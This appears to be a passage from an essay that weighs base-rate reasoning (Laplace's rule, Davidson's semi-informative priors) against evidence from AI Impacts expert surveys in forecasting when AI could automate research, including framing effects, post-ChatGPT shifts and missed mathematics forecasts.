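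Brooks's rules do not lead to 2060, however, because their longer periods are about adoption rather than what AI can do. Brooks also describes a "gold rush" once a technology works in the laboratory, when major improvements on the same idea arrive every six months or so. If automated researchers are an improvement on language models, they belong to that phase. If they need a new idea that someone starts work on now, the rules put their arrival ten to twenty years away, between 2036 and 2046.

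### Sixty-seven years without success

The simplest way to turn a run of failures into a forecast is Laplace's rule of succession. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen every day so far. For AI, treat each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance *p* of success, and start by considering every value of *p* from 0 to 1 equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the chance of *n* failures in a row is 1/(n + 1). The chance that another failure follows is therefore

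(1/(n + 2)) / (1/(n + 1)) = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

which leaves a chance of 1/(n + 2) for success.

People usually date the field of AI from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. By 2023, when AI Impacts ran its survey, that made 67 years without human-level AI. The chance of success in the next year was then 1/69, or about 1.4%, and the chance of success within *m* years was

m / (m + 68)

This reaches 50% after 68 more years, in 2091. By 2060 it is 35%.

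This rule puts the even-odds date about as far in the future as the starting date is in the past, so each further year of failure makes it two years later. The rule looks cautious today only because the field is old. In 1972 it would have given 1989, earlier than almost three-quarters of the 67 computer scientists expected.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) rejects Laplace's starting assumption, which implies that AI researchers had a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance of succeeding in their first ten. Those chances are implausibly high for an ambitious research project, so Davidson starts from a much lower one, based on how long comparable projects have taken. A "prior" is a probability held before seeing the evidence, and this one is "semi-informative" because it uses a little general knowledge but nothing about how AI works.

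In Davidson's preferred version, a yearly chance that starts at 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* years of failure. Davidson's central value of *N* is 300, so the 64 years of failure up to 2020 reduce the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364.

Davidson concludes that AI's long history of disappointment is not strong evidence that AGI is far away, because it hardly changes the estimate. Someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must mostly be relying on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

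### Counting effort instead of years

A calendar year is an odd unit for counting attempts, since a year when a handful of people worked on AI counts as much as one when many thousands did. If each year of work by one researcher counts as an attempt instead, Laplace's rule gives even odds once researchers have done as much work again as in the field's whole history. Davidson cites growth of about 11% a year in AI papers. If the total amount of work grows at that rate, it takes between six and seven years to double, so the even-odds date moves from 2091 to about 2030.

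Davidson prefers a less dramatic method, which counts every 1% increase in the total work so far as an attempt. This allows for ideas becoming harder to find. The date then becomes earlier only if AI research is growing faster than research usually does. American research as a whole grew by about 4.3% a year, so AI research, growing at 11%, gets about two and a half times as many attempts per year as a typical field. For computing power, an attempt is a 1% increase in the most computing anyone has used to develop a single AI system.

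These were the chances of AGI by the end of 2036, as seen from the start of 2021:

| What counts as an attempt | Starting chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% |
| One year | 1/300 | 4% |
| 1% more research work | equivalent to 1/300 a year | 8% |
| 1% more computing power | equivalent to 1/300 a year | 15% |

Counting in years from a starting chance of 1/300 puts the even-odds date at 2389, 366 years after 2023. Counting research work instead, and assuming it grows by 11% a year, puts the date at about 2210. Neither date is a serious prediction, because research can't grow that fast for two centuries, but changing the unit shortens the wait by almost half.

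The figure for computing power is higher partly because Davidson gives weight to a later starting date, around 2000, when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. The figure also depends on future spending. The largest training run by 2036 costs $100 million in Davidson's cautious scenario and $100 billion in the aggressive one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so spending passed the cautious scenario's 2036 figure within two years of the forecast.

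Davidson's overall estimate, which combines these methods, was 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The estimate is for AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and for no more money. This is a harder target than automating AI research.

A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to Davidson's model, objected that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial" with a sensible probability, and called the approach "useless". Davidson's partial answer is to set the starting chance by estimating how likely success was within the first twenty or fifty years. It then hardly matters whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But the forecast still depends on that estimate, which requires choosing past cases for comparison.

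### Which past cases to use

Davidson considered four reference classes. The last column of this table applies the model to each, counting years:

| Reference class | Starting chance | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
| The same, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4% |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |
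| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |

Estimates from even one reference class differ by a factor of three, depending on how generously you read the history. Davidson's lower limit for that class is 1/3000, which gives about 0.5%. Davidson calls all of these arguments fairly weak and encourages readers to enter their own numbers.

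The choice is just as open for the automation of AI research. The second premise of base-rate caution requires comparing today's forecasts with those of the 1960s, but the forecasters were in very different positions. In 1962, Good was forecasting 16 years ahead, starting from the problem of building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Someone who predicts an automated researcher by 2028 is forecasting less than two years ahead, and OpenAI's agents already complete 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that people give them, so the record of long-range forecasts like Good's is a poor basis for judging this one.

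A cautious person can reply that every generation has found some reason why the record of past AI forecasts doesn't apply to it. This is a fair warning against choosing a reference class to suit the conclusion, but it applies equally to people who choose the 1960s as their reference class.

### What the record leaves out

Davidson describes the model as estimating what you should believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not arrived. You would give the same forecast whether current AI could barely play draughts or could write most of a research paper. Davidson lists this as a weakness, and notes that some people consider the missing information the most important evidence.

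AI's progress on research tasks should usually count for more than a prior based on how long people have worked on AI. The progress is more direct evidence, and the prior's own author considers it highly subjective. If you know only that a neighbour has been building a boat for ten years, you might reasonably expect it to take about ten more. Once you have seen the neighbour painting the finished hull, you should mostly disregard the ten years.

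Earlier optimists also had evidence of progress. Some of the first AI researchers thought that a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. In the 1980s, expert systems, which applied rules taken from human specialists, succeeded commercially. One of them, R1, was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986, but the field still entered an "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest. Progress in chess and expert systems proved to be a poor guide to general intelligence. Today's tests measure research tasks directly, so the same mistake is less likely, but it is still possible if the rest of a researcher's job is very different from those tasks.

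### Obstacles that nobody has named

People often discover obstacles only when they run into them, so Keller, the imaginary professor who says 2060 without any opinion about what AI lacks, may still have a real argument. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that MIT's AI laboratory was in "explosive growth" in 1974. A few years later progress looked harder, because methods that had worked in simple demonstrations did not work on larger problems. The field's founders had also known that they did not understand how people think, but most expected to overcome that within a few years.

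Self-driving cars are a recent example. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left traffic lights dark across much of the city. The driverless taxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. That day they passed more than 7,000 dark signals, the requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked junctions. Probably nobody in 1987 listed this among the obstacles. A forecast that expected unforeseen problems to keep turning up would have been more accurate than one that allowed time only for a few known problems.

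Doubting a forecast without naming an obstacle can be sound. It justifies adding time to the forecast, but the amount added needs its own justification. In 1962, Good expected a wait of 16 years, and 64 have now passed, so the wait will be at least four times as long as he expected. OpenAI's target of March 2028 is about 16 months away. If that wait also ran four times as long, the date would move to 2032. It would have to run about 25 times as long to reach 2060.

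Keller can object that a problem that takes thirty years to solve will take thirty years whether the researchers' deadline was two years away or twenty. According to Brooks, neural networks took roughly half a century to get from the standard model neuron of 1960 to the image-recognition success of 2012. But unexpected discoveries can also bring dates forward, as language models did for many tasks. To defend 2060 in particular, Keller has to believe that a hidden obstacle probably exists and is one of the rare ones that last for decades.

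An obstacle of that size should eventually show up in the measurements, for example as a halt in the growth of the tasks AI can complete. It could go unnoticed for longer if it affects work that nobody measures well, such as choosing a question worth a year of research.

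## Testing whether the dates rest on arguments or on caution

Nobody can count how many respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey had an obstacle in mind, like Marsh, and how many relied on the record of past forecasts, like Keller. But the two kinds of reason should lead to different patterns in the dates. AI Impacts has asked about the same events in several wordings and years, and some of the events have since happened, so it is possible to look for those patterns.

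### What each kind of reason predicts

Marsh's date depends on the belief that AI lacks a particular ability. Rewording the question doesn't change that belief, so it shouldn't change the date. The date should stay about the same from survey to survey while AI lacks the ability, and change a lot once AI acquires it.

Keller's date should also stay the same when the question is reworded, because a track record implies a probability for any year. It should change only slowly over time, since one more year without human-level AI, or one forecast that came true, makes little difference to a seventy-year record.

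People who have never thought about the question should give dates that vary widely with its wording. If AI Impacts asks again after six years, the same number of years will probably still sound about right to them, so their date will be six years later. Asterisk describes an extreme version of this called Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that people always forecast that transformative AI is about 30 years away. Thirty years is soon enough to be interesting, but far enough away that the forecaster will probably have retired and nobody will ask which current research could lead to it.

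| Basis of the date | When the question is reworded | From one survey to the next |
|---|---|---|
| A named obstacle | stays the same | steady, then a jump when the obstacle gives way |
| Caution from past forecasts | stays the same | slow drift |
| No considered reason | swings | about as far away as before |

The published figures are averages over hundreds of people whose reasons surely differ, so these tests can detect only kinds of reasons that are common enough to affect the average.

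### One event, two forms of the question

Half of the respondents answered the timing questions in years and the other half in probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that the first group gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the second group gave it a 50% chance within 34 years.

Those figures come from fitted curves, but the raw answers are just as far apart. Adamczewski gives the median answer to each question, for HLMI (every task) and FAOL (every job):

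| Event | Years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | Chance within a given time |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 5, 20 and 50 years | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| FAOL | 40, 70 and 100 years | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

Answers to the two forms differ clearly for HLMI, but for FAOL they differ less than the dates for a 50% chance suggest. One group gave FAOL a 10% chance after 40 years, and the other gave it 10% within 50 years, the longest period it was asked about.

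The effect also appears when the question is about one familiar job rather than all human work. About 85% of respondents given the first form expected even odds that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, compared with only about half of those given the second.

This is the cleanest test in the survey, because both forms ask about the same event with the same definition, and AI Impacts assigned people to them at random. A doubling of the wait therefore counts against both Marsh's kind of reason and Keller's. It suggests that many respondents had no particular year in mind. Someone who is unsure may give middling percentages for whatever range of years the questionnaire offers, and a range that runs to 40 or 50 years would produce a late date.

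But a doubling is still a limited change. A respondent might have a real but imprecise reason, such as "decades, because robots are hard", which rules out next year but fits both 20 years and 40, so the answer depends on the question's wording. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. AI Impacts itself says that people should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

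Someone could take this test further with existing data. Grace and colleagues asked people how much thought they had given to the timing of HLMI, and have published the anonymized answers. If the few who said "a great deal" gave nearly the same date in both forms, that would be good evidence that they had reasons for their dates.

### Every task against every job

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is much larger than this, and its size has varied from survey to survey:

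| Survey | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The two questions differ in ways that could have led a thoughtful person to give different dates. If they nevertheless describe the same event, the gap between the dates is a huge framing effect, and it would be hard to believe that respondents had reasons for either date.

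Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations for why respondents gave a much later date for the automation of all jobs than for HLMI. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. This probably explains little of the gap, because respondents would have to expect a catastrophe that set AI back by most of a century. Respondents may also have thought of tasks as mental work and of jobs as including physical work. In that case, the later date mostly reflects expectations about robots and is weak evidence about jobs that people do at a keyboard.

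A third possibility is that respondents took FAOL to mean that employers had replaced their workers, although the question told them to consider feasibility, not adoption. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, makes this mistake when it describes the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If reviewers who could consult the paper misread the question, respondents trying to finish a questionnaire in 16 minutes could have misread it too.

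The order of the questions may also matter. Just before the FAOL question, respondents had to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that would happen. FAOL can't come before the last occupation becomes automatable, so anyone who had just answered 2150 for, say, judges or nannies had to give at least 2150 for FAOL. AI Impacts apparently didn't ask the HLMI group to name the hardest task first, so that group may have pictured typical tasks, which are easier.

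Finally, respondents may share Narayanan's view that a job is more than its tasks. They would then have a reason for the gap, and the later date would be the better guide to when AI could do a researcher's whole job.

If respondents were thinking of physical work or adoption, their date for the AI researcher's job may also be far later than when they think automating it will be feasible. If they were thinking of the work between tasks, the date may be a considered judgment. AI Impacts could find out by showing people both definitions side by side. Those who had a reason for giving different dates would keep them and explain why, and the rest would presumably bring the dates together.

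A stable belief about tasks and jobs is unlikely to explain everything, because between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier while the FAOL date moved 26 years later. Progress in AI can hardly have brought one closer and pushed the other so far away. Chance may account for some of the change, since only 97 people answered about FAOL in 2016 and 202 in 2022. Still, averages that move this much are a poor basis for any claim about the 2100s.

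### What people see in their own area

Another check on the dates is to project from progress in respondents' own areas of AI. This gives 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL.

The remaining time may be even shorter, because the method that Grace and colleagues describe gives the total time an area needs to reach human level, including the years already spent. For an area that had made a quarter of the necessary progress in five years, the method would give 20 years, though only 15 would remain. If the published figure of 19 years comes directly from that calculation, the typical area would reach human level some years before 2042.

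The comparison is rough because, as Grace and colleagues point out, some areas are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and AI could reach human level without every method getting there. Still, they would find it surprising if most people expected their own field to reach human level much earlier or later than AI as a whole. By that standard, respondents' first-hand experience gives the FAOL date little support.

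### Region and experience

If respondents based their dates on technical obstacles, it shouldn't matter much where they went to university, because language models have the same weaknesses everywhere. But all three surveys found that people who had studied in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who had studied in North America, so the 11-year gap between graduates of Asian universities and other respondents wasn't peculiar to 2023. The two groups may work in different areas of AI or read the English questions differently. But the result fits more easily with attitudes that people pick up from those around them, such as the norm against speculation that Conitzer and Russell describe.

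Grace and colleagues divided respondents into four groups by how long they had worked in their field, and found no significant difference between the groups in when they expected HLMI. If researchers learned caution by watching forecasts fail over a career, veterans should have given later dates than newcomers. Respondents' citation counts made no difference either.

This is some evidence against Keller's story that a long career teaches caution, but it isn't strong. The comparison by experience covered only about 200 people, with between 36 and 65 in each group, so it could have missed a difference of several years. Young researchers may also learn caution from their supervisors. The median respondent had worked in their main area for only five years, so they had probably joined it during the boom. Any caution they drew from earlier decades would have come from other people.

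### Thirteen years in fourteen months

Respondents' date for HLMI barely moved from 2016 to 2022. If they had just repeated the same number of years, as Platt's Law predicts, it would have moved to 2067. The steady date fits people waiting for an obstacle to be overcome, but cautious people would also change their date slowly.

Then, between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the date moved 13 years earlier. The wider sample wasn't the cause, because people from the newly added publication venues gave almost the same date as the rest. Base-rate caution can't easily explain the shift either, because a 67-year record of disappointment doesn't become much weaker evidence in fourteen months.

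The obvious cause is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. If respondents were reacting to what these systems could do, some dates should have moved much more than others. The next table shows how much the wait for a 50% chance shortened among people who answered in years. The figures are averages that leave out the most extreme answers, and a little over a year of each drop is the time that passed between the two surveys.

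| Milestone | Wait shorter by | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| FAOL | 38 years | 13 to 62 |
| AI researcher's job | 22 years | 9 to 35 |
| HLMI | 12 years | 8 to 17 |
| Write a bestselling novel or story | 6 years | 2 to 10 |
| Surgeon's job | 6 years | 0 to 12 |
| Retail salesperson's job | 3 years | 1 to 6 |
| Fold laundry | 1 year | −3 to 5 |
| Truck driver's job | 0 years | −3 to 2 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 0 years | −7 to 7 |

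In little more than a year, the date respondents gave for automating the AI researcher's job moved two decades closer, while the date for truck driving didn't move closer. General excitement about AI would have brought both dates forward. So would a habit of cutting every wait by the same proportion, since respondents put truck driving about 12 years away in 2023 and a cut like the one for HLMI would have taken several years off that. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could write prose and code but could not drive, fold laundry or do advanced mathematics, and the dates moved roughly in line with those abilities. This is the best evidence in the survey that many respondents based their dates on what AI could and could not do.

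The pattern has exceptions. The date for a robot that beats the fastest human runners in a five-kilometre race also moved a few years earlier, although chatbots did not cause that change. With more than thirty comparisons, one or two should look significant by chance. It is also odd that a single year's products moved the dates so much when the previous six years had moved them so little, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020.

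A comparison with Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate forecasts, suggests that respondents reacted late. According to Asterisk, the Metaculus date for general AI moved much earlier around April 2022, when Google published a paper showing that larger language models kept improving as predicted. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it. The academics answered their survey that summer, after Google's paper, and gave almost the same date as in 2016. They changed it only after the public had seen a chatbot. They may, reasonably, have been waiting for a demonstration, but anyone who thought the date depended mainly on scaling already had the relevant evidence. The Metaculus estimate has also been unsteady, since its forecasters took 20 years off after GPT-3 and then added 15 back for no apparent reason.

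### Dates that slipped

Most dates for single tasks moved later, even though the dates for human-level AI moved earlier. Grace and colleagues compare answers for 18 tasks with those from the 2016 survey, and respondents in the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the tasks. Asterisk compares median answers for 32 tasks, and the dates for 27 of them moved later between 2016 and 2022, typically by about three years.

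If you expected a laundry-folding robot by 2021 and there was none in 2022, you have to name a later year. But some of the dates that moved later were for things AI had already done. In 2019 the program Pluribus beat leading poker professionals, and all three judges who scored the milestones agreed that it could have won the World Series of Poker. Respondents in 2022 expected AI to reach that milestone in 2027. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs in 2025, four years after it first did so.

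Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about a task AI could already do, and so imagined a harder version of it. Asterisk checked this by looking at five other milestones, which ChatGPT reached about three months after the 2022 survey closed. Respondents had put them between four and ten years away, about as far away as the other milestones. Only someone inside OpenAI could have known about the release, but a person who knew which obstacles remained would have expected these tasks to come sooner than most.

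Asterisk's overall scores for the two surveys are very different:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones that AI reached earlier than the median forecast | 6 | 9 |
| Milestones that AI reached later, or had missed by 2023 | 6 | 0 |
| Outside respondents' 90% range | 1 | 8 |

The 2016 respondents' impressive accuracy may have been largely luck. An article in Asterisk suggests that the 2016 and 2022 respondents probably gave much the same answers, putting tasks that sounded easy about three years away, medium ones five to ten years and hard ones about fifty. Those estimates turned out to be right when made in 2016 but wrong when made in 2022, because AI had advanced in the meantime.

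The order of the forecasts is a better test of expertise than the dates, since someone who is too pessimistic about every date can still know which milestones will come first. Asterisk puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order in the 2022 survey at only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Respondents expected AI to beat the best human players at Angry Birds before it managed any other task, but it still hadn't done so when Asterisk published its scores in 2023. This weakens the case that the dates reflect detailed knowledge of obstacles. However, AI had reached few of the milestones by then, and judging when it reached one involves some guesswork.

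Other people have done better over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored a group of mostly early-career forecasters, half of whom expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research and development were mostly accurate. This shows that people who give early dates aren't simply overexcited, though accuracy over one year doesn't validate a forecast for 2030.

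### Famous problems in mathematics

The most dramatic test so far concerns mathematics. In 2023, respondents expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top journals in 22 years and to solve a famous unsolved problem in 27 years, or 2050, placing both among the most distant of the 39 tasks. They expected it to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before either.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers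 that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859.

Whether respondents were wrong depends on what they were forecasting. In the survey question, the machine receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans", so it doesn't have to think of the problem itself.

The condition about human input is harder to check. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, people supplied an important idea, and the result doesn't strictly meet the survey's wording. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force. They relied heavily on AI, but they led the work themselves, so their proof doesn't count. The Riemann proof counts only if the people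 involved did no more than set the problem, which is unclear from the phrase "found with AI".

Defending the forecast on this basis would be pedantic. The survey's definition of feasibility allows a lab up to a year to build the system, and even if the agents had a hint in September 2026, a lab could very probably do without one by September 2027. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems, so the milestone doesn't depend on who thought of what in one case.

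How bad a miss is this? Assume for illustration that the chance of success is the same every year. If even odds are 27 years away, the chance of success within three years is

1 − 0.5^(3/27) ≈ 0.07

or about 7%. (A gamma curve with a shape of 2, which starts more slowly, gives between 1% and 2%.) Events with a 7% chance do happen, and it would be unfair to pick out the worst miss from a long list and treat it as typical. Six of the 39 tasks were more than ten years away, with waits of 12, 12, 17, 19, 22 and 27 years. On the same assumption, and if the tasks are independent, there was a 53% chance that AI would manage at least one of them within three years. One early success among the six is no scandal. It is more damaging when added to the nine early arrivals out of nine in the 2022 survey.

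The respondents may have had quite a good reason for their mathematical dates. AI was poor at mathematics in 2023. The expected wait for publishable theorems did not change when ChatGPT arrived, which is what we would expect if they believed that mathematics needed a kind of reasoning that chatbots lacked. If so, they based their forecast on a specific bottleneck, although the forecast was wrong.

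If so, the date should have moved once AI began to overcome the obstacle. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers that December and has since published the results, which are newer than the 2023 figures. According to Todd, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous unsolved problem in about 2054.

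The forecast date had therefore moved about four years later during a year of rapid progress in this ability. Todd's figure may have been averaged differently, which could explain the four years, but there is no sign that the date moved much earlier. Forecasts put the milestone 27 years away in 2023 and about 30 years away in 2024, as Platt's Law predicts, but it was reached less than two years after the 2024 forecast.

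Academics weren't unusual in this. Todd, a member of LEAP's expert panel, gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. Todd also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September. In Todd's scoring of the past 18 months, AI experts underestimated progress, and the general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated it more. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. An explanation for late dates that applies only to universities, such as academic culture, is therefore incomplete.

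### The late dates that remain untested

Most of the late dates can't be scored yet. Respondents expected AI to wire a new house in 2040 and to research and write a good machine-learning paper in 2042. They gave later dates for proving publishable theorems (2045), automating the AI researcher's job, and full automation of labor (FAOL).

The events of 2026 may not have settled the theorem milestone, because its wording is more demanding than that of the unsolved-problem milestone. AI must prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously", and it must also come up with them. A system that proved the Riemann hypothesis, for example, would not have shown that it could have thought of the hypothesis itself. For the machine-learning paper milestone, the nearest result is The AI Scientist's workshop manuscript, and a workshop is easier to get into than the main conference.

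The mathematics forecast was too late, and the same population of researchers produced these dates by the same method. These dates are therefore probably somewhat too late as well, though not all equally. Most of the milestones that came earlier than forecast involve text, code or mathematics, while laundry folding came later. Writing a machine-learning paper resembles the first group, since the survey supplies the research question and the experiments run on computers, so 2042 is probably much too late. Wiring a house is more like folding laundry, so there is less reason to think its date is too late.

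An AI researcher's job falls somewhere in between. Much of it is code and mathematics, but researchers can't use a proof checker to find out whether a research direction was worth a year. The mathematical results don't test whether a machine can judge research directions, because in each case people had posed the question long before.
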